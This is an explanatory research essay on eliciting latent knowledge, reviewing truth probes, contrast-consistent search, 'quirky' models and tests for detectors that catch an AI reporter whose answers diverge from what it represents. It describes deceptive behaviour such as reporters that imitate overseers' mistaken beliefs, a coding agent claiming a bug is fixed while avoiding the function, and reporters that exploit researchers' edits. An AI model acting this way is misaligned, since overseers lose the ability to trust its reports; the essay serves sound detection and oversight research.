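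Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model used the direction the probe found. They added this direction to the activations for a false statement and checked whether the model then called the statement true. A score of 0 means this had no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident as it was about real truths. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction learned from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85, and 0.97 when they subtracted it to make true statements seem false. A logistic regression trained on the same data classified statements about as accurately, but its direction scored only 0.33 and 0.52. The direction from the likely-text data scored 0.70 and 0.54, which Marks and Tegmark couldn't explain, so a high score does not prove that a direction represents truth.

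This test could even mislead the vault's owner. If she chose the direction with the most influence on an informed simulator's answer, she would choose the one for the observer's belief, because changing the observer's 0.96 affects the answer and changing the predictor's 0.03 does not.

### Training without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find truth without labels. They started with contrast pairs like those described earlier, in which a question appears once with "Yes" and once with "No". Let *p*⁺ be the probability that the probe gives to the "Yes" version being true, and *p*⁻ the probability that it gives to the "No" version. Exactly one version should be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), therefore looks for the linear probe that minimises the average, over all questions, of

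*L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always answered 0.5 would satisfy it. The second term, the confidence loss, penalises that probe because it is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. A probe that called both versions false would have a low confidence loss but a high consistency loss. The table applies the full loss to these two useless probes and to two possible readings of the SmartVault.

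| What the probe returns | *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both versions false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The predictor's estimate | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| The observer's estimate | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |

To answer a question, the method averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ and outputs "Yes" if the average is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because a consistent probe with all its answers reversed is still consistent. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy.

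They tested six models on ten datasets. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the test tasks, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7 per cent. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent, so in this case the model's activations still distinguished right answers from wrong ones when its replies had become less reliable.

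### Why the labels don't separate truth from human belief

People label the training data for a supervised probe, so its training is ambiguous in the same way as the reporter's. A direction that follows the predictor's estimate can fit the labels as well as one that follows the observer's belief. On the night of the theft, the first would read 0.03 and the second 0.96. If the probe has learned the second, its output matches the reporter's "Yes" and the alarm does not go off.

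A human simulator is an especially hard case because it can't answer without representing the observer's belief. The diamond's location may be harder for a linear probe to read than that belief, for example if the predictor records only what occupies each point in space.

Removing the labels doesn't solve the problem. In the table, the predictor's estimate has only a slightly lower loss than the observer's, and that is because it is more confident. If the observer had been 99 per cent sure, the observer's loss would have been lower.

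Contrast pairs add another difficulty, because the predictor's 0.03 stays the same whether the researcher appends "Yes" or "No". A probe that read only this number would give both versions the same probability, and the best it could do is 0.5 for each. The probe could give 0.03 for one version and 0.97 for the other only if the network had compared the appended answer with the predictor's estimate, which an informed simulator doesn't need to do.

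The owner could instead train a supervised probe to detect the diamond's location rather than the truth of a sentence. She would train it on the predictor's activations, recorded before the reporter says anything, from many nights when she knew where the diamond was. She would need a new probe for each question. If the predictor also models people, the probe could still learn the observer's belief.

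Marks and Tegmark note that, because they used only uncontroversial statements, they can't tell with their truth probes whether a model represents truth or a feature such as "commonly believed". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that truth probes probably capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs, because models learn mostly by imitating human writing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a similar problem with instructions. A probe trained only on answers that comply with instructions can't distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer, so it may fail even though a linear probe trained on better examples could still recover the truth.

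Better examples could include popular misconceptions that experts have labelled false. A direction that represented ordinary opinion would fit these labels badly, but one that represented expert opinion would fit them well and still fail on a theft that no expert could detect. Christiano and colleagues found the same limit when they considered having a trusted operator label the vault's data.

### Probes that found Alice's opinion

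In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can minimise the consistency method's loss. Suppose *h* is 1 if the question has an even number of words and 0 otherwise. A probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* is always consistent and confident, so its loss is zero, although it has nothing to do with truth. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it, so they also ran experiments.

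In the first, they asked whether film reviews were positive or negative and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The unsupervised methods' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

They then replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copied, gave her opinion on whether the review was positive or negative, and asked for the model's own view. Her opinion was chosen at random, but the unsupervised probes predicted it accurately and failed to predict whether the review was positive. With a model tuned to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically.

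A third experiment is closer to the vault example because the prompt doesn't state Alice's opinion on the item being classified. The model had to classify short texts by topic. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice answered correctly except when the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. The experiment used 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting values. On new texts about companies, almost half of them predicted Alice's wrong answer, though they performed well on other topics. Two other unsupervised methods mostly still predicted the correct topic.

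Farquhar and colleagues concede that they don't know whether these probes tracked Alice's beliefs. In the experiment with a stated opinion, a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. In the third experiment, it could do so with a rule that reversed the answer for companies. Farquhar and colleagues do establish that a probe can meet the logical requirements for truth while tracking something else.

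Their supervised probes worked well throughout, but they were trained on correct labels, which often contradicted the inserted word or Alice's opinion. The owner has no such labels for nights when the truth contradicts what people believe.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a partial remedy by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately before looking for truth. This raised the average accuracy of CCS in the test with Alice's stated opinion. The method can reduce the effect of a prominent distraction, but it doesn't identify which of the remaining directions represents the system's own belief.

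### Whether researchers could list the candidates

Collin Burns had already considered that the method might find what a human would say. He expected few features in a model to have the logical structure of truth. Researchers could then find them all, for example by repeatedly searching for directions uncorrelated with those already found, and compare them. If eight candidates remained, three well-chosen yes-or-no facts would be enough to pick one out.

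Farquhar and colleagues think the list would be much longer. Representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, and various superstitions, would help a model predict text from the internet. Burns replied that a model need not represent all of these for every question. Working out what one celebrity thinks of a statement would do little to improve its predictions unless the prompt calls for that opinion.

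Even a list of two would be difficult to produce for the vault, because the observer's belief and the predictor's estimate agree on most nights. Their correlation is about 0.84 over the 100 invented nights used earlier for the Bullshit Index. A search that found the observer's belief first and then looked for something uncorrelated with it could miss the predictor's estimate.

Burns also suggested a way to choose between the two. On questions too hard for any human, the feature for human opinion should be close to 50 per cent, while the feature for the model's own belief should be close to 0 or 100 per cent. This could work for an obscure question in mathematics, where people know they don't know the answer, but it fails on the rigged footage because the observer is 96 per cent sure. The owner could select the direction using mathematics and then apply it to the vault, but she would have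 to assume that the same direction represents the system's beliefs about both.

Burns guessed that the models of 2022 represented roughly what a human would call true, and that only more capable models would have a separate feature for their own beliefs. If so, CCS's early success is weak evidence that it can tell a model's beliefs from what a human would call true. Burns didn't claim to have solved this problem.

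### Models trained to answer as Bob

The strongest evidence for truth probes comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, in which Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular systematic mistake when it contained Bob. On addition problems with Bob in the prompt, for example, a model accepted a sum only if the first digit was one too high. The team trained each of eight base models separately on twelve datasets, producing 96 quirky models.

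The main test follows ARC's problem closely. Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt. To measure how much of the model's knowledge a probe recovered, they used

(AUROC of the probe − AUROC of the floor) ÷ (AUROC of the ceiling − AUROC of the floor)

The ceiling is a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts, which had an average AUROC of 0.87. The floor is a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, which averaged 0.53. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, had an AUROC of 0.79 and recovered 75 per cent of the gap between floor and ceiling. It recovered 89 per cent when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

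In Alice's contexts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe can learn to track either. When Bob's name appeared, probes on middle layers usually still indicated the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which the probe's performance on data like its training set was nearly as good as at its best layer.

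In one task, the prompt asks whether Bob thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere, and the model has learned to say yes if the city is east of Greenwich. The best method recovered 92 per cent of the gap. The activations therefore contained information about the city's real hemisphere even when the model gave Bob's wrong answer.

This is encouraging for an informed simulator, but the test is easier than the vault because Bob is wrong about easy questions too. A direction that represented his opinion would have fitted the correct labels badly during training, even in Alice's contexts. In the vault, the observer is right on every night with a reliable label, so the training data don't rule out a direction that represents the observer's belief. The experiment shows that probes can avoid copying the model's output, but not that they can avoid copying a belief that matched every training label.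 Bob's mistakes also follow simple rules, whereas a human simulator infers what someone would conclude from the evidence.

The unsupervised methods did worse with more data. CCS recovered 54 per cent of the gap when Mallen and colleagues fitted it to Alice's easy questions, but only 15 per cent when they fitted it to all the questions, including Bob's. Adding the hard questions hurt CCS even though a method that needs no labels should be able to learn from them. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' explanation that unsupervised methods pick up whatever is most prominent, since the difference between Alice and Bob is prominent in the combined data.

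Mallen and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for unusual activity instead of a contradiction. It records probe readings at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measures how far new readings depart from that pattern. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. In the vault, probes at different layers might agree on ordinary nights and disagree when the predictor's estimate differs from the observer's belief. That disagreement could alert the owner even if the owner didn't know which layer to trust.

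However, the detector may have responded partly to the name. On three datasets where the model behaved much the same for Alice and Bob, a version using logistic regression still scored between 0.78 and 0.85. The detector might also flag an unfamiliar but harmless night as unusual.

### Falsehoods that people believe

More recent studies test truth probes on false statements that some people accept. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* used 15 characters from the past and, for each, 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed. One of Charles Darwin's was that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Training a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on 300 in-character answers made it identify itself as the character 98.4 per cent of the time. But the average truth-probe score for these false statements rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is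 the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

This suggests that a model can learn to speak for someone without adopting that person's beliefs, as an informed simulator would. von Klinski and colleagues likewise built a probe that recovered a model's usual belief during role-play. But after training, statements with Darwin's kind of error scored 0.43 on the scale. Training had added only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before. A probe that measured only truth should score them near 0. They may have scored higher because people once believed them, or because they are harder than the simple facts used to train the probe.

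Other kinds of training changed the scores more. A method that teaches a character's values and self-descriptions, as well as its answers, raised the score by about 0.12. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model harmful more generally, raised the score of false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28. Training a reporter on human answers could similarly change what the system represents as true, so that its answers no longer contradicted its beliefs. This is less likely in the vault, because the predictor still has to forecast what a new camera would show.

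Conversation can also change a probe's reading. In *Not One Belief*, researchers fitted a truth probe to a small Qwen model's first answers, then kept the probe fixed while the user said more. The reading moved with the answer the model kept. The paper also cites a study of two models working together, where one model's assertion could shift the other's representation of whether a claim was true. Some of these shifts may be reasonable, because what a partner says can be evidence. But if the reading follows whichever answer the model settles on, comparing the two won't reveal a mismatch.

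*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to answers that models had written themselves. The readings predicted whether a model would retract an answer, and the paper suggests that the probes track what the model believes, which can differ from the truth. This interpretation is more hopeful for the owner, who wants to know what the system believes. However, a human simulator might retract an answer only when a person would, and a probe that tracked the observer's belief would predict those retractions too.

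## How to test a detector on this kind of answer

Each experiment so far lacks some feature of the vault case. Bob's mistakes follow a simple rule, sycophantic users state their opinions in the prompt, and the models with hidden goals reason about the truth before denying it. A decisive test needs a model that learned its answers from overseers and represents a fact those overseers get wrong. Researchers must also be able to identify the model's false answers without relying on its other answers.

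### Building the model

Researchers can build such a test only where they know the truth themselves. Mallen and colleagues point out that researchers can't measure progress in a domain where even experts struggle. They describe a substitute called sandwiching. Experts who know more than the model provide the answers for scoring, while people who know less, or whom the experimenters deliberately hinder, provide everything else.

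*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes a vault of this kind. In its short, generated Python programs, a list called the vault starts out holding a diamond, and a protector and a robber each run a few lines of code. Three measurements then check the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector rewrites the vault's code so that the shine and description checks pass. The robber then removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, so the hardness check passes too. The researchers call this a fake positive. In a real positive, all three checks pass and the diamond is still there.

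Roger and colleagues wanted to turn a model that predicts the measurements into one that classifies whether the diamond is there, without training it on the truth about tampered programs. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of their four datasets but left room for improvement.

Researchers could make a human simulator by training a reporter on the answers of people who see only the measurements. In this vault, however, the rule "say yes if all three checks pass" would probably predict those answers, so the reporter would not need to model anyone's reasoning. Harder material would help, such as the tasks Wen and colleagues used. They gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, and compared their verdicts with correct labels. Even before training on feedback made the model more convincing, people misjudged 41 to 43 per cent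 of the answers and 31 per cent of the programs. Researchers could train the reporter on the questions where several people make the same mistake, because a model can't learn to predict careless slips.

Testers would then have to check that the model represents the truth. In the code vault, they could ask it to predict the result of a measurement that nobody had used before, such as a line of code that prints whether the original diamond is still in the list. This would test for the knowledge outside the suspect answer, as Cooney and colleagues' belief checks do.

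They would also have to check that the model gets its answers by predicting people. They could do this by keeping the program fixed and changing the overseer, following the arithmetic experiment by Harris and colleagues. In that experiment, false approvals rose with the suggestibility of the evaluator described in the prompt, while a control model trained on shuffled descriptions approved false answers at a high rate regardless of the description. In the vault example, the description could state whether the overseer has read the rewritten code. On a fake positive, a human simulator should answer "No" for an overseer who has read it and "Yes" for one who has not. A direct translator would answer "No" both times.

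### Comparison groups and the choice of definition

A detector might flag disagreement cases because of something they share with other answers, so researchers need to score it on several groups:

- disagreement cases, where the model represents the truth and gives the overseers' mistaken answer;
- cases where the overseers are right and the model agrees with them;
- honest mistakes, where the model's own forecast is wrong too;
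- instructed lies, which show whether the detector works at all on this model.

The definition of a lie determines which groups of answers count as positives, so changing the definition can reverse the ranking of two detectors. As an invented example, suppose each group contains 100 answers. An *intent detector* flags 90 of the instructed lies and 2 answers in each other group. A *mismatch detector* flags 90 of the instructed lies, 90 of the disagreement cases and 2 answers in each remaining group. The table shows their balanced accuracy under three definitions.

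| What counts as positive | Positive groups | Intent detector | Mismatch detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement intended to deceive | Instructed lies | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| A statement that contradicts what the system represents | Instructed lies and disagreement cases | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Any false statement | Instructed lies, disagreement cases and honest mistakes | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Both detectors behave the same way in every row. In the first row, the mismatch detector scores lower because it flags 90 disagreement cases, which are the answers the vault's owner most wants to know about. A benchmark that infers beliefs from the model's replies, as MASK does, would also treat those cases as honest, so it would rank the detectors in the same order as the first row.

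Cooney and colleagues use balanced accuracy because it doesn't depend on the ratio of lies to honest answers, but it does depend on the mix of cases within each class. With 200 instructed lies instead of 100, the intent detector's score on the second row would rise from 0.72 to 0.79, even though it would still miss nearly every disagreement case. Researchers should therefore report the share of answers flagged in each group.

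Easy cases can inflate a score in the same way. In the code vault's main training set, 40 per cent of the untrusted programs are real positives, 10 per cent are fake positives, and at least one check fails in the other 50 per cent. If a failed check always means the diamond is gone, a classifier that reads only the measurements would have an AUROC of (50 + ½ × 10) ÷ 60, or about 0.92, for telling whether the diamond is there. Yet it can't detect any case in which a program fools the sensors. Roger and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring only how well a method ranks real positives above fake ones, a measure on which the same classifier gets 0.5.

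### Paired worlds

The Alignment Research Center's 2022 prize results describe a behavioural test that compares two worlds. The diamond is safe in the first, but in the second a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to show it in place. The predicted footage is identical, so a human simulator answers "Yes" in both worlds, while a direct translator answers "Yes" in the first and "No" in the second.

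Several contestants wanted to use this difference in training by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more or respond more to changes in the predictor's state. The Center's counterexample is the reporter mentioned earlier, which uses the predictor's state as a random seed to pick a world that fits the footage. It picks each world with the probability a person would assign to it, then answers every question as though that world were real. Its account of a burglary could be detailed and consistent even if nobody had touched the diamond. Asking again wouldn't expose it, because it picks the same world whenever the state is the same.

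In the earlier example, a person who has watched the footage gives the diamond a 0.96 chance of being there, so this reporter answers "Yes" 96 per cent of the time in either world. If the seeds for the two worlds are independent, its answers differ in 2 × 0.96 × 0.04, or about 7.7 per cent, of pairs. A plain human simulator's answers never differ, so a reward for variation favours the random reporter even though its answers give no more information about the diamond.

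In an experiment, researchers can identify the random reporter by the direction in which its answers change. Over 1,000 pairs, it would answer "Yes" for the safe world and "No" for the theft about 38 times, and the reverse about 38 times. A translator with an accurate predictor would get all 1,000 pairs right. Researchers can check the direction because they know which world is which. The vault's owner doesn't, so the test can show how a reporter behaves in the laboratory but can't warn the owner of a real theft. It also can't distinguish between the informed, uninformed and strategic simulators, because all three could answer "Yes" in both worlds.

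Paired worlds can test detectors as well as reporters. If a human simulator answers "Yes" in both worlds, a monitor given only the footage and the reply must score both cases the same. A probe that scores the theft higher must be using other information in the system. That information might only show that the camera was hacked, so researchers need a third world in which someone hacks the camera but the diamond stays where it is. The "Yes" is true there, so a detector of mismatches between knowledge and report should not flag it. Roger and colleagues left comparable programs out of their validation set because they wanted to discourage tampering, and a tampering detector does that as well as a diamond detector. A test for mismatches would have to include those programs.

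Researchers can also test a detector on a series of worlds that change by degrees. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a robber puts a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the untouched room. Each attempt takes half as long as the one before, until the tenth is too quick for the camera to catch. A translator gives much the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, while a human simulator answers that the diamond is gone in the first nine and then abruptly switches to answering that it is there. The rule "answer similarly when the predictor's state is similar" fails for training reporters, because a predictor may store the world in a form where a tiny change, such as inserting the word "not", changes the meaning completely. Researchers who control the robber don't need that rule, because they can see whether the answer changes when the diamond moves or when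 the evidence disappears.

Researchers could edit the predictor's state to represent a theft, instead of building a second world, and check whether the reporter's answer changes to match. Abram Demski proposed something similar in the same contest, with the reporter defining the smallest edit that would change its answer. The counterexample is a reporter that normally simulates a person but monitors one part of the predictor's state for edits. It treats any edit it finds there as an instruction about which imaginary situation to describe. Its answers then change as the researchers hoped, although it still doesn't translate anything. Edits chosen without the reporter's help would be harder for it to exploit, but researchers would have to know where the predictor stores the diamond's location.

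### Which labelling problems remain

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack the examples they would need to evaluate any detector of strategic deception, because each example needs a confident label of the model's intent. They claim that nobody can currently show that a detector works, not that detectors are bound to fail. They identify three problems with existing examples, some of which matter more than others when the target is a mismatch between what a system represents and what it reports.

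A model that misbehaves whenever a trigger phrase appears may be planning to deceive or may just be reacting to the phrase. To tell which, researchers have to find out what it would do in other situations. This distinction matters much less for a mismatch detector, because an informed simulator's "Yes" counts as a positive example even if it is a reflex. But researchers still have to show that the system represents the truth.

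**Role-play.** In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When the researchers asked it who was most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed someone in AI research or engineering. A model that takes a scenario for fiction may not be trying to deceive anyone. Disagreement cases avoid this problem if the question is sincere and the prompt doesn't assign a character. The instructed lies in the comparison group still have the problem, so a detector may be correct not to flag some of them.

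**Prompts that change beliefs.** When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, the researchers found it very hard to make Gemini take back the claim. With MASK's characters, asking the model to stop role-playing almost always worked. The researchers suspect that the Qwen prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, which would make its false answer sincere. This problem applies fully to a mismatch detector, because a model might represent an empty vault when it forecasts the output of code and a full one when a person asks about the diamond. ARC's design reduces the risk because the reporter reads the same computation that produces the forecast. With an ordinary language model, researchers should look for the belief in the same conversation as the answer. They should also vary whether they ask for the forecast or the answer first, since making a forecast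 could change the answer.

The paper then discusses five ways around these problems. One is to target statements that the model knows to be false, whatever its intentions. This is close to the right target for human simulators. Evaluators would not have to label the model's intent, though they would still have to establish what it believes.

A second workaround is to label answers using the model's written reasoning. The label is clear if the reasoning states a plan to deceive, but this method treats all deception that the reasoning doesn't mention as harmless. It would be actively misleading for a simulator that writes out an observer's reasoning, because it would label every disagreement case honest and penalise any detector that flagged one.

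Researchers can also fine-tune a model to hold a known belief, for instance by training it on many invented documents that treat a claim as fact. This could give the model knowledge that its overseers lack, which the proposed test needs. Smith and colleagues cite evidence that the method sometimes fails to implant the belief, especially an implausible one, so researchers have to check that the model holds it, as they would with any other belief. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that affect the model's behaviour beyond what it asserts. The diamond's location is a good example, because it changes what the model predicts a new camera would show.

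Studying models in everyday use can reveal when an agent's actions contradict its words. If a coding agent reports a bug as fixed but then avoids running the affected function, its behavior gives some evidence of what it represents. For human simulators, however, the most important examples are the ones people don't notice, so observation alone would mostly collect mistakes that somebody eventually caught.

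The last workaround is to train a detector on simple deception and hope that it generalises to strategic deception. Nobody can test whether it does without examples of strategic deception. The mismatch target is easier to test, because researchers could build disagreement cases and measure whether a detector trained on instructed lies recognises them. Wen and colleagues' failed probe is the nearest existing comparison, but they didn't establish that their model knew its programs were wrong.

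Smith and colleagues also propose testing detectors with games, which don't require a label for each statement. Two equally good players should each win half the time, so if giving one of them a lie detector raises that player's win rate, the detector must be useful. A human simulator has no reason to lie to win a game, but a version with two vault owners could work, and it wouldn't require deciding whether the simulator's answers are lies. Both owners receive the same reporter's answers and pay a fee each time they open the vault to check, but only one has the detector. If that owner loses fewer diamonds for the same spending, the detector helps.

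### What a low number of flags means

Suppose that a reporter gives 1,000 answers, that 50 of them are disagreement cases and that a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest answers. If the detector catches 95 per cent of disagreement cases, the expected number of flags is

0.95 × 50 + 0.01 × 950 = 47.5 + 9.5 = 57.

About five in every six flags are then correct. If the detector instead scores disagreement cases like honest answers, it flags 1 per cent of everything:

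0.01 × 50 + 0.01 × 950 = 10.

The detector flags an average of only 0.5 disagreement cases, and does so by chance. Their scores do not distinguish them from the false alarms.

An overseer who sees ten flags might conclude that the reporter is reliable. But if there had been no disagreement cases at all, a working detector would also have flagged about ten answers. The count rules out only the combination of many disagreement cases and a detector that catches them. Suppose the overseer starts out thinking it equally likely that there are 50 disagreement cases or none, and separately gives the detector an even chance of working on them. After seeing ten flags, the probability that the 50 cases are there falls from 0.5 only to

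(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.33.

The probability would fall to about 0.09 with 90 per cent confidence in the detector, but only to 0.47 with 10 per cent confidence. How reassuring a low count is therefore depends almost entirely on evidence about how the detector handles disagreement cases, and a high score on instructed lies doesn't provide that evidence.

Even for deliberate deception, the published detection rates depend on how the threshold is set. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception* and found that the released code set its threshold using the scores of individual tokens pooled from all the harmless replies, instead of each reply's average score. With the threshold set as the paper describes, the share of deceptive replies caught at a 1 per cent false-positive rate fell from at least 96 per cent to 73.2 per cent. In the example above, a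 detector that caught 73.2 per cent of disagreement cases would produce about 46 flags instead of 57.

A high count can also mislead an overseer who checks all 57 flags by watching the footage again. She will agree with the reporter about the 47 or 48 disagreement cases, because those are the cases where the footage misleads people. She may then decide that the detector's false-positive rate is nearly 6 per cent and raise the threshold until the flags stop. She has to check the flags by a method the reporter's training didn't depend on, such as opening the vault.

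The same kind of check would be useful to her when the count is low. If 5 per cent of answers are disagreement cases, opening the vault after 59 randomly chosen answers gives her about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. She should choose from all the answers, not only the flagged ones, because a detector that can't recognise these cases leaves nearly all of them unflagged.
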